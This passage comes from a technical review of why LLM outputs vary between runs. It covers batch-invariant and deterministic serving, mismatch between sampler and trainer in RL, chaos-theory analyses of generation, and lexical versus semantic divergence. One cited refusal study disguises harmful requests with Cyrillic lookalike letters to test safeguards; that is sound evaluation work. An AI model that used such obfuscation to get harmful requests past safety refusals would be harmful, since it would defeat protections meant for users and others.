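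Their own system, LLM-42, avoids this by checking tokens after writing them. The server writes a few dozen tokens with its ordinary kernels, then recomputes them together in a batch of fixed shape, which always uses the same order of addition. If a token differs, the server discards it and everything after it, substitutes the recomputed token and continues from there. It also replaces the stored keys and values, because these can differ slightly even when the tokens match. Only requests that require determinism go through the check, and in the 11-request test the server generated 911 tokens per second. When every request required it, LLM-42 rewrote 0.3% of tokens on a set of chat conversations and 11% on a set of scientific papers.

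CoRun uses ordinary kernels but keeps the batch's shape constant. Most of these kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the shape doesn't change. CoRun therefore processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch to a constant size with dummy entries while generating replies. Zhao and colleagues measured 19.4 milliseconds per generation step with ordinary serving, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. BlockLock also fixes the shape, but only for requests that need protection.

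Detent comes closest to ordinary speed. Xin and colleagues point out that even with batch-invariant kernels, a server may choose its kernel based on the batch. Detent fixes the values used to make that choice and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic. If the traffic changes, the tuned settings can be slow. In the worst case, a workload took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for another workload as it did with its own.

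Support has widened since 2025. An earlier version of vLLM's guide to its deterministic option, *Batch Invariance*, required Nvidia's H-series or B-series chips. The current version still labels the feature beta but covers AMD and Intel chips as well as Nvidia's. On Huawei's Ascend chips, vLLM needs a separate library of operations. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists a mode that works with several attention kernels, though one of them, FlashInfer, can't reuse cached prompts in it. Both programs leave determinism off unless whoever runs the server turns it on. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels with "minimal performance overhead", which DeepSeek uses for debugging and to keep behaviour consistent in later training.

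### Higher precision and different chips

The alternative is higher precision, but running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, converts 16-bit weights to FP32 just before each use, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between set-ups.

The number of flips that remain depends on how often the top two logits are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between them at 2.6 million positions. For small $x$, the share of positions with a gap below $x$ was about $\rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. Making the errors ten times smaller therefore makes flips about ten times rarer, but only exact agreement eliminates them.

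Changing the type of GPU shifted this gap by a median of 0.063 in BF16 and by no more than 0.000036 with LayerCast. For a rough estimate, take $\rho$ as 0.1 and assume that every token receives the median shift. Half of the shifts widen the gap and do no harm, so the chance of a flip per token in BF16 is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 0.063 \approx 0.3\%$$

At that rate, about 96% of 1,000-token answers would diverge, compared with about 0.2% with LayerCast. Cooper and colleagues found that 31% to 100% of problems diverged in BF16, depending on the model and test, while at most 0.51% diverged with LayerCast.

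Their comparison used three Nvidia chips, the A100, L40S and H100, which have 108, 142 and 114 cores respectively. Kernels that ignore the batch size can still differ between chips, because software often uses the number of cores to decide how many parts to split a sum into. For one matrix multiplication, a common rule for keeping all the cores busy split each sum into 2 parts on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100.

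The hardware differs too. Tensor cores, the units that normally do matrix multiplication, add several products in a single instruction. Nvidia doesn't document how they round and order these additions, and the details change between generations, so a programmer can't get identical results from two generations by rearranging the code.

In September 2026 Cooper and colleagues introduced ReproFuse, which uses the chips' ordinary FP32 instructions instead of tensor cores. Rounding in those instructions follows a published standard, and ReproFuse splits sums according to the dimensions of the matrices alone. In seven tests of matrix multiplication, all three chips produced exactly the same bits with ReproFuse, while in none of the seven did all three match with LayerCast. ReproFuse also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, mainly because it reads the weights from memory in 16 bits. But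 for the small multiplications used when a model writes text, its kernels took about 2.4 times as long as the same kernels with tensor cores.

With ReproFuse, the three chips produced different text on only one problem across 12 combinations of model and test. In that problem, two tokens had exactly equal scores on the H100 and very slightly different scores on the other chips. The difference came from the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace. The final answer was the same on all three chips.

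LLM-42 and ReproFuse therefore solve different problems. LLM-42 keeps a request's output the same when server load changes, but only on one type of GPU. ReproFuse also makes most of the arithmetic independent of the GPU, but without using the fastest hardware. CoRun's guarantee has limits similar to LLM-42's: it doesn't cover changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or the number of GPUs that share the model.

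### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Small numerical differences can also damage a model during reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the trainer makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. A fast serving program called the sampler usually generates the answers, while separate software computes the changes to the model. Both use the same weights, but they round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

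The standard method assumes that the answers come from the distribution the trainer is adjusting. If the sampler gives token $x$ probability $\pi_s(x)$ and the trainer gives it $\pi_t(x)$, engineers can correct an average of some quantity $f$ by weighting each sampled token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_t}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_s}\left[\frac{\pi_t(x)}{\pi_s(x)}\, f(x)\right]$$

Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without importance weighting, which corrects for differences between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities. The reward collapsed partway through, at about the same time as those probabilities diverged sharply. Training went smoothly with importance weighting, and also without it when the sampler and trainer computed exactly the same probabilities, which kept the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, at zero.

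*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect more directly by changing only the sampler. With vLLM as the sampler, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. With a sampler that matched the trainer bit for bit, the reward reached 0.753. The average mismatch per token was small, but the log-probabilities of a few tokens differed by as much as 1, which is nearly a factor of three in probability.

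Two simple repairs failed in a further experiment with a smaller model. In the first, the trainer recomputes the probabilities of the sampled tokens, but those aren't the probabilities that produced the answers. In the second, the trainer uses the sampler's probabilities but still calculates each update with its own arithmetic, so the improvement may not carry over to the sampler. In the first ten steps of one test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction. Xin and colleagues also saw the reward collapse from 0.733 to 0.436 when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary kernels. With matching kernels, the reward reached 0.843.

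Corrections can also work without exact agreement. The same diagnostic study found a combination of existing corrections that closely tracked its exact run. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of importance weighting that limits large ratios more strictly for tokens the model is confident about. This introduces some bias but makes training steadier.

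The slowdown from requiring exact agreement has varied widely. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports an exact run 2.4 times slower than the ordinary one, while Xin and colleagues report at most 1.18 times the ordinary time per token. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which the sampler and trainer share one definition of the model and one specification of every detail that affects rounding.

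A training run can be repeatable even if the sampler and trainer don't agree exactly. LMSYS got identical curves from two separate runs while still listing exact agreement between the two programs as future work. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a guide from the widely used training library verl, estimates that making runs repeatable typically reduces throughput by 10% to 30%. It recommends repeatable runs for debugging, regression tests and research, but not for production.

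### Repeatable is not the same as representative

When Thinking Machines Lab got the same text about Feynman 1,000 times, the 1,000 copies contained no more information about the model than one copy would have. Doing the arithmetic the same way in every run makes the model choose the same token at each near tie, but it doesn't make that token any more probable. The standard deviation across such runs is zero however close the probabilities are, so someone who saw only the output might think the chosen token was far more probable than the others even where two were almost equally likely.

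The choice of fixed arithmetic is somewhat arbitrary. Xin and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems with two Detent settings, each tuned for a different load. Both were batch-invariant, but they added numbers in different orders and didn't always produce the same text. One scored 93.48% and the other 94.16%, a net difference of nine problems. There is no reason to treat either score as closer to the model's true accuracy, and the gap is well within the statistical uncertainty of a test of this size.

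Determinism also doesn't show how the model would answer a reworded question. It guarantees the same output only for the same sequence of tokens, and even an extra space can change that sequence.

Defenders of determinism can accept all of this and still need repeatable runs. An engineer looking for a fault that appears only in certain batches has to be able to reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues mention finance, healthcare and law, where an auditor may need to replay the exact response a system gave, whether or not it was typical. Exact replay also lets an outsider with the same set-up check that a provider ran the model it claims.

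There is also a strong case for using deterministic servers in controlled comparisons. On the same 1,319 problems, changing only the load on an ordinary SGLang server changed 33 of the model's answers, though its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A researcher who tried a new prompt on that server and saw 30 answers change couldn't tell whether the prompt or the load was responsible. On a deterministic server with everything else held constant, the prompt must have caused the changes, although a different fixed order of addition might have produced different ones.

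Sampled replies can also be repeatable. In its deterministic mode, SGLang gives the same reply when the same request is sent with the same seed, and different seeds can give different replies. A researcher can draw 100 replies to each of two prompts, compare the two sets, and later reproduce any of the 200 exactly by reusing its seed.

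## Second view: text generation behaves like a chaotic system

A deterministic server gives identical replies to identical requests, but a slightly different request may still get a very different reply. Weather forecasts are also sensitive to small changes. In meteorologist Edward Lorenz's simplified weather equations, tiny differences in the starting state grow until the forecasts have nothing in common, even though each follows exactly from its starting state. This is popularly called the butterfly effect, after the idea that a butterfly flapping its wings could eventually alter the weather. Several researchers have looked for the same behaviour in language models.

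### What makes a system chaotic

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chaotic systems are deterministic and nonlinear, and they depend sensitively on their starting conditions. A deterministic system's present state fixes all its later states. In a nonlinear system, effects are not proportional to their causes. Sensitive dependence means that two almost identical starting states eventually lead to very different ones.

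A simple rule has all these properties. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.1, the rule gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Starting from 0.1001, it gives 0.2002, 0.4004, 0.8008 and 0.6016. The two sequences look alike at first, but the difference between them doubles at every step. After ten steps the values are 0.4 and 0.5024, and after twelve they are 0.6 and 0.0096.

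The Lyapunov exponent, written $\lambda$, is the average exponential rate at which two nearby states separate. If the states start a distance $|\delta_0|$ apart, their distance after $t$ steps is roughly

$$|\delta_t| \approx |\delta_0|\, e^{\lambda t}$$

for as long as it remains small. A positive exponent means that differences grow, and a negative one means that they shrink. For the doubling rule, $\lambda = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per step. Starting the two sequences a thousand times closer together would delay their separation by only about ten steps, because $2^{10}$ is about 1,000. This is why better measurements extend a weather forecast by so little.

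Chaotic systems combine stretching, which separates nearby states, with folding, which keeps every state within bounds. In this rule, doubling is the stretching, and dropping the whole-number part is the folding, which keeps the numbers between 0 and 1. If the rule only doubled, the two numbers would still move apart, but both would increase without limit and the system would not be chaotic.

Solving the growth formula for the exponent gives $\lambda \approx \ln(|\delta_t|/|\delta_0|)/t$. The strict definition takes the limit of this expression as the starting distance goes to zero, and then as the time goes to infinity. Neither limit carries over easily to a language model, because text cannot change by less than one token and replies end.

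### A disturbance that stays hidden until one token changes

Greedy decoding resembles a chaotic system. It is deterministic when the arithmetic is fixed, the network is nonlinear, and each chosen token becomes part of the next input. The text also stays fluent and on topic when a small change makes it diverge, which loosely corresponds to a chaotic system's state staying within bounds.

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) tested the resemblance on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, using greedy decoding. The prompts called for long answers, such as a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. Before the first layer, the model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Swapping a word changes these numbers by a large amount that the experimenter can't adjust, so the team added a small random disturbance to the prompt's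 embeddings instead.

The disturbance, measured as one vector of all the changes, had a length of 0.00025 to 0.0005. A much smaller one would have been lost in FP16 rounding error, and a much larger one could have changed the first token. The team then compared the two runs' hidden states, the lists of numbers that the last layer produces for each token.

About 90% of pairs separated in the same way. At first both runs chose identical tokens and differed only in their hidden states, where the distance between the runs could shrink. Eventually one token differed, and the distance then rose abruptly and soon levelled off.

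Jaca and colleagues fitted the exponential growth formula to these distances, but the fits were generally poor because the distance rose in large jumps. They conclude that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. They instead use the first-divergence position, treating earlier divergence as a sign of stronger chaos.

Jaca and colleagues also compared the meaning of the texts. A separate program converted each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. By this measure, the runs still stayed close and then separated, but more gradually. The researchers attribute this to each embedding combining many tokens. Averaging makes even a sudden change look gradual, so the smoother curve isn't evidence of exponential growth. It does show that the runs came to differ in meaning as well as in their internal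 numbers.

Two further measurements suggest chaos but do not prove it. The first used recurrence plots, which mark every pair of moments at which a system is in nearly the same state. The plots for the model's last layer contained many short diagonal lines, which appear when two stretches of a run resemble each other for a while and then diverge. The Lorenz equations produce similar lines, but a text that returns to a topic and then moves on could produce them too. The second measurement found that the last-layer states occupied far fewer dimensions than the 1,536 available, as the states of a chaotic system often do. The team presents its dimension figures as a sign of structure, not as precise estimates.

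### How differences grow and shrink inside the network

Jaca and colleagues calculated how strongly each part of the network responds to small changes in its input, to find out which parts enlarge a disturbance. A part whose maximum stretch (the largest factor by which it multiplies a small change) is above 1 can enlarge a disturbance in at least one direction.

The feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, had a maximum stretch above 1 in every layer. Their average stretch over random directions was above 1 in all but the first few layers. Attention could also enlarge disturbances in every layer, and its maximum stretch grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so it would about double for a text four times as long.

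When a disturbance changes only the information that attention averages, the averaging mixes it and can't amplify it beyond a limit set by the model's parameters. But a disturbance also changes the weights in the average, which determine how much each token contributes. According to the team, these changing weights cause the amplification that varies with the text.

Normalisation limits the growth of a disturbance. It removes the part that only makes a token's list of numbers larger and divides the rest by the list's size, so if an earlier block has enlarged the whole list, the disturbance shrinks by the same factor. Residual connections, which add a block's input back to its output, let the disturbance continue through the network even where normalisation has removed part of it. The paper compares this combination of growth and restraint to stretching and folding.

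When the team followed a disturbance through all the layers, it grew quickly in the first few, stayed level in the middle and shrank in the last few. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to its starting size, down to a floor set by FP16 rounding. Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini gave qualitatively the same results for the separate parts and for the layers.

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, had earlier defined a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" by treating layers as steps in time. In Qwen2-14B, small disturbances mostly shrank in shallow layers and grew in deep ones. The team also defined an exponent for repeated token generation but didn't measure it. In a separate test, setting the smallest 5% of values to zero in every layer reduced accuracy on Chinese multiple-choice questions by more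 than 20%. The team counts this as sensitivity to initial conditions. But that term refers to the effect of a small change in the starting state of an otherwise unchanged system, and the test changed the calculation in every layer.

A third group uses "chaos" to mean irregular rounding. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) moved a prompt's embedding in extremely small steps and recorded the final hidden state of a single forward pass in FP32. Most steps changed nothing, and a few made the hidden state jump. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions, the median rate of change was zero and the mean was almost nine million. The mean is so high because each jump, though never more than about 0.015, is divided by a far smaller step.

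Such jumps could still reverse a near tie. Islam and colleagues tested a fine grid of disturbances around an input chosen so that two tokens had almost equal scores, and about 16% of neighbouring grid points had different winning tokens. Most of the irregularity disappeared when they averaged many slightly varied passes. One estimate of the model's sensitivity fell from over 900 to about 600, close to the 615 expected without rounding. They studied rounding errors within one pass, so their results don't show how differences grow as a model writes.

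### Limiting how far back attention reaches

In ordinary generation, attention is the only part of the network that carries information from one position in the text to later ones. Jaca and colleagues used this to test how a disturbance in the prompt reaches the reply. They let each token attend only to a fixed number of recent positions, called the window, and recorded when the disturbed and undisturbed runs first chose different tokens.

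| Attention window | What happened to the two runs |
|---|---|
| One token | They never diverged |
| Very small | They diverged almost immediately |
| Intermediate | They stayed identical to the end |
| Large | They diverged consistently, but later |

With a window of one, each token attends only to itself, so the disturbance cannot spread to later tokens. With a very small window, the few disturbed tokens at the end of the prompt dominate the first choices. For intermediate windows, the team suggests that more shared context protects the first few tokens from the disturbance. Both runs then write identical text until the disturbed prompt is out of reach, after which nothing remains to make them differ. A large window keeps the prompt within reach, so the disturbance can still change a choice much later.

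The experiment shows that attention carries the disturbance. It also shows a difference from the doubling rule, under which a difference between two states never disappears by itself. With intermediate windows, the difference between runs disappeared completely, because the runs had produced the same tokens and the model could no longer attend to anything else. The result also depends on the size of the disturbance, which was 0.0001 here, smaller than in the main experiments.

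### When the model feeds back mixtures of tokens

If discrete tokens are what prevents a measurement of the exponent, a natural test is to remove them. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, did this by changing what the model reads after each step. The program doesn't choose one token. It averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back:

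$$F(x) = \sum_i p_i(x)\, e_i$$

Here $x$ is the current input, $p_i(x)$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$, and $e_i$ is that token's embedding. If "existence" has a probability of 21% and "question" 20%, they contribute almost equally to the next input. A small change in the probabilities changes the average slightly, so small differences can persist.

The prompt stays fixed, and each new average replaces the previous one. The model therefore has a memory of one mixture, and its text never grows longer. In models that share one set of embeddings between input and output, a small difference changes at each step according to

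$$DF = \frac{1}{T}\, \Sigma_p\, J$$

$J$ describes how strongly the network's final hidden state responds to its input, $\Sigma_p$ measures how widely the embeddings of the competing tokens are spread, and $T$ is the temperature. When one token has nearly all the probability, $\Sigma_p$ is close to zero, so differences shrink. A small change in the scores moves the average embedding a long way when several tokens with dissimilar embeddings compete.

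Jones measured the exponent by running two copies of the loop from states one millionth apart, recording how far they separated at each step and resetting the distance each time. Jones counted a setting as chaotic if the exponent exceeded 0.001 and the states did not repeat in a cycle of up to 32 steps. The study covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Some experiments also used steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal state. Without steering, eleven of the fourteen conventional models that Jones tested on regular grids still became chaotic at some temperatures.

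In Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 7% of the settings in a broad range of temperatures and steering strengths were chaotic. In a smaller region that Jones selected for close study, 30% were chaotic. Of 192 chaotic settings sampled there, 143 stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps, and the others settled into repeating cycles. For unsteered models with seven and eight billion parameters, the largest exponents were between 0.30 and 0.88 per step. At those rates, a difference of one millionth becomes large in roughly 15 to 50 steps.

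Jones also found independent evidence that this is chaos in the standard sense. Many simple systems become chaotic through period doubling, in which a cycle of 3 steps becomes one of 6, then 12, then 24 as a setting changes. In a wide class of systems, the intervals between doublings shrink by a factor that approaches 4.6692. Jones measured a final ratio of 4.6688 in one sequence of doublings.

The printed text can repeat while the state behind it is chaotic, because the program can print only the most probable token at each step while feeding back the whole mixture. Along one line of settings, 182 were chaotic, and in 65 of them the printed tokens repeated exactly throughout 2,000 steps. In the clearest case, the loop kept printing the same seven tokens. The same token was always the most probable in the last position, but its probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254 and never settled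 into a cycle.

In 64-bit arithmetic, rounding differences also changed the text of chaotic loops far more often than that of repeating ones. Jones ran 192 loops of each kind, then changed only how the computer grouped them into batches, which can alter the rounding. The printed text changed in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the repeating ones. In BF16, whose rounding errors are far larger, the internal states of almost all the loops, chaotic or not, separated within one or two steps.

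These loops closely resemble Soft Thinking, a published method in which a model reasons with mixtures of tokens before answering. On 256 school mathematics problems, changing the batch size altered 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with Soft Thinking, compared with 2.3% under ordinary greedy reasoning. These results don't show that the mixtures caused the increase, because feeding back only the most probable token in the same procedure still altered 17.6% of answers, and the difference between 17.6% and 21% is too small to separate from chance. The procedure got at most 30% of answers correct, compared with 89% for ordinary greedy reasoning.

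Jones found a similar pattern in three stronger reasoning models. Nearly all the changed answers came from problems where the model ran out of tokens. On problems that the model finished both times, changing the batch size altered 3 of 480 answers with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with ordinary sampling. Sensitive internal states therefore had little effect on the answers to problems these models could finish.

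The study also shows why Jaca and colleagues' measurements of separate network parts can't establish chaos. In one repeating eight-step cycle, each step could stretch some difference by a factor of between 1.2 and 21, but every difference shrank over the whole cycle because later steps compressed what earlier ones had stretched. A system can therefore be stable even if the maximum stretch in every layer is above 1.

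### Why the exponent doesn't carry over to ordinary text

Jones doesn't claim that ordinary generation is chaotic. As the temperature approaches zero, one token gets nearly all the probability, except at ties, so the mixture approaches a single token and the loop approaches greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, the loop can feed back only a finite number of different inputs, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat from there.

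This particular argument matters little in practice for an ordinary model. If a model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and reads only the last 3,096 tokens of a text, it has a finite number of possible inputs, but that number has about 16,000 digits. Computer simulations of the weather also have a finite number of states, and nobody rejects them as studies of chaos because of it.

The more serious problem is that choosing a token erases small differences. Unless two tokens are exactly tied at some step, a small enough disturbance changes none of the choices in a reply of fixed length, and the two texts are identical. Their difference is then exactly zero, and the definition of the exponent requires the logarithm of that difference, which has no finite value. Under the doubling rule, by contrast, the difference after $t$ steps is $2^t$ times the original one, however small that was.

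The hidden states still differ slightly while the texts agree, so an exponent could in principle describe how that difference changes. But in the typical pair that Jaca and colleagues describe, the estimated exponent was negative during this period, which means the difference was shrinking. This conflicts with their suggestion that the disturbance accumulates until it crosses a threshold. A near tie between the two leading tokens explains the split without any growth. Du and colleagues' comparison of number formats supports this explanation. Rounding error reached about the same level whether or not the outputs diverged, but the gap between the two leading tokens was far smaller where they diverged.

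Making disturbances smaller should also only delay the split by a fixed number of tokens if differences grow exponentially, but should make it proportionally rarer if the split depends on near ties. Cooper and colleagues' tests on different chips allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. Higher-precision arithmetic made the typical shift between the two leading logits at least 1,750 times smaller. Even with an exponent of only 0.05 per token, exponential growth would cancel that reduction in about 150 tokens, since $\ln(1{,}750)/0.05 \approx 149$, and most long answers would still diverge. But the share of problems with diverging answers fell from between 31% and 100% to at most 0.51%.

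One can define an exponent for discrete tokens by counting how many differ, but the result depends heavily on the procedure. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, arranged tokens in a ring and had a model repeatedly replace each one based on its neighbours. Two rings that differed in one token used the same random draws, so any later difference came from that token. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, the number of differing tokens grew exponentially once training had passed an early stage.

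Some of the results were caused by the ring rather than the model. Vera Zúñiga measured a sharp transition between order and disorder to three decimal places, then found that it depended on the set-up. In the ordered state, newline tokens filled most of the ring. Placing one special token at the start of the model's input reduced their share from 74% to 24%.

The ring also rewrites its tokens, which ordinary generation never does. When Vera Zúñiga inserted a wrong token into ordinary generation, the error persisted in all 32 trials on each of three small models. Persistence alone doesn't show chaos, because the wrong token can't be erased and would remain even if every later token were unchanged.

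Random sampling complicates the comparison further, because it can make two runs diverge even when they start from the same state, whereas sensitive dependence requires a difference in the starting state. When Jaca and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, the structure they had interpreted as chaos in the last layer broke down. A fixed seed would make generation deterministic again, but most chatbot users don't control the seed.

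The direct evidence from ordinary generation is also narrow. The 90% figure and the sentence comparison come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model using greedy decoding. The tests on Phi-4-mini examined how disturbances pass through the network, not how often two long replies diverge or how far apart they end up.

### What remains of the butterfly effect

Text generation resembles a chaotic system in one respect: a disturbance too small for anyone to notice can change the rest of a reply. The size of the disturbance isn't enough to predict whether this will happen, because the outcome also depends on which candidate tokens are nearly tied, often hundreds of tokens later.

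Small disturbances don't grow steadily in ordinary text as they do in a chaotic system. Most change no token, and the rest act suddenly. A weather forecaster who knows the exponent and the error in today's measurements can estimate how many days a forecast will remain useful, but no comparable calculation exists for text. This difference helps engineers, because reducing errors a thousandfold prevents most replies from diverging at all, whereas it would only briefly delay divergence in a chaotic system.

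## Third view: wording changes while meaning mostly holds

Two replies can diverge at an early token and still mean the same thing, as when the Feynman replies used different names for the same birthplace. According to the third view, most divergence is lexical (the words differ) and only occasionally semantic (the content differs).

Counting changed words doesn't separate the two. Consider these sentences:

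- "We close at six in the evening."
- "Our shop shuts at 6 pm."

They share only the word "at", but a customer learns the same thing from both. Now consider another pair:

- "You can take these tablets with alcohol."
- "You can't take these tablets with alcohol."

Six of the seven words are the same, and the advice is the opposite.

### How often the result changes

The best evidence for this view comes from reruns in which the text often changed but the scored result rarely did. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave open models with seven or eight billion parameters 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. In some tests they disguised the requests, for example by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes. They used greedy decoding, and another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

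Zhang and colleagues repeated a test with the same model and the same prompts, and only 12% to 58% of the replies were identical byte for byte. The verdict on whether the model had refused changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. They attribute the differences to batching.

The flips also nearly cancelled each other out. The study's main measure, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused, varied by only 1 to 6 percentage points over four to eight runs per model.

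Programming tests, such as Du and colleagues' comparison of number formats, show a similar pattern. Fang and colleagues changed the number format or GPU type used to run two diffusion language models. This changed 34% to 55% of the programs, compared with 3% to 10% of the pass-or-fail results. A program can use a different variable name and still pass its tests.

Results on mathematics problems are less stable. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score better. To see how noisy the scores were, they compared results from the same starting instruction across runs. On 600 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, up to 9.8% of the results flipped between two runs. On short tasks that asked only for a category label, the highest rates were 0.7% to 1.5%.

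Accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed between 61.0% and 64.3% because most of the flips cancelled out. The two runs that differed most had a flip rate of 9.8%, or 59 problems, but their scores could differ by at most 20 problems. At least 20 problems must therefore have flipped in each direction.

| Study | Task | Replies with different text | Results that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Programming | 73.8% | 2.4% |
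| Zhang and colleagues | Refusals | 42% to 88% | 1.0% to 4.3% |
| Fang and colleagues | Programming, diffusion models | 34% to 55% | 3% to 10% |
| Hu and Tang | Choosing a category | Not reported | Up to 1.5% |
| Hu and Tang | School mathematics | Not reported | Up to 9.8% |

Hu and Tang point to length, since long replies are the most sensitive to batching. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics solutions had a lower limit (320 tokens) than the replies in the refusal study (512). The task probably matters too, because a heavily reworded refusal can still be a refusal, whereas one wrong digit can spoil a calculation. The models also refused 91% to 99% of the harmful requests written in lookalike letters, so few of those decisions can have been close enough to flip. The two studies used different models and servers, and neither tested these explanations.

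### Deciding whether two texts mean the same

All these flip rates depend on a rule for deciding when two replies count as the same. The simplest rule is answer matching, which extracts the final answer and ignores the rest. For GSM8K, Hu and Tang look for a number after a marker that introduces the answer, then for one after the words "answer is". If they find neither, they take the last number in the text, so a change of word order can flip the score without changing the content. A solution that ends "She pays $18 and has $2 left" would count as 2, while "She has $2 left after paying $18" would count as 18.

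Answer matching can also miss real differences. It counts a sound solution and a lucky guess as the same, and scoring answers only as right or wrong does the same for all wrong answers. Fang and colleagues found that changing the number format in one of the diffusion models changed the chosen option on 2.3% of questions in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, averaged over pairs of formats. Only 1.3% of questions changed between right and wrong, since the other changes were from one wrong option to another.

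Embedding similarity works on replies that have no single right answer. It is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embeddings, $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. But shared topic and vocabulary also raise the score, so the two sentences about tablets could score high despite their opposite advice.

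For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's replies to one request exceeded 0.8. Replies paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that replies to different requests are too easy a comparison, since they share neither topic nor format. They instead measured pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8, so a similarity of 0.8 doesn't establish that two replies express the same idea. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition of ideas remains after this correction.

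Mutual entailment is a stricter test. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) uses this test to sort answers into groups. It compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and adds it to a group if the two texts entail each other. If no group fits, the answer starts a new one. The two sentences about closing times would form one group if they are about the same shop, and the two pieces of advice about tablets would go in separate groups.

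This test can be too strict. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example of two correct descriptions of mammals, one of which adds "like humans and dogs". The shorter description doesn't entail the longer one, so the test separates them. It can also separate answers that give the same facts in a different order. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a graded alternative that can treat two answers as related without calling them equivalent.

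Once a program has sorted the answers, it can measure how much they vary in meaning. If group $C_k$ has probability $p(C_k)$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p(C_k) \ln p(C_k)$$

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of France and words every answer differently, but nine answers mean Paris and one means Lyon. Treating each wording as a separate outcome gives an entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Grouping the answers by meaning gives about 0.33, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about wording. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) argues on these grounds against relying on token probabilities, which mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. This example counts answers equally, whereas the usual method weights them by the probabilities the model gave them.

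No automatic method exactly reproduces human judgement of which answers mean the same thing. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a person's grouping of answers with those produced by three methods: a language model asked about entailment, a dedicated entailment classifier and a method based on embeddings. The methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on various measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect, and none was best on every measure.

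Researchers can also use a language model to judge the replies, as Zhang and colleagues did. They checked their judge against two models from other families on a sample of 200 replies. The judge labeled a reply as a refusal when the other model labeled it as engagement in 4% to 5% of cases, depending on the comparison, and the reverse happened about as often. These rates are as high as the flip rates in the reruns.

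The judge wasn't perfectly consistent. When it reread unchanged replies to disguised requests, its verdicts differed from the recorded ones by up to 4 percentage points. Some of the flips may have come from this inconsistency, in which case the models' decisions were steadier than the figures suggest. However, the judge also had instructions to count a reply that only repeated the request as a refusal, so a change from a polite refusal to a meaningless echo, or the reverse, would not count as a flip.

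### Do the texts come back together?

Different wordings could also lead to the same content if models favour certain ideas. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, points out that outputs can use a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially one meaning, and argues that training a raw model to be an assistant narrows its range.

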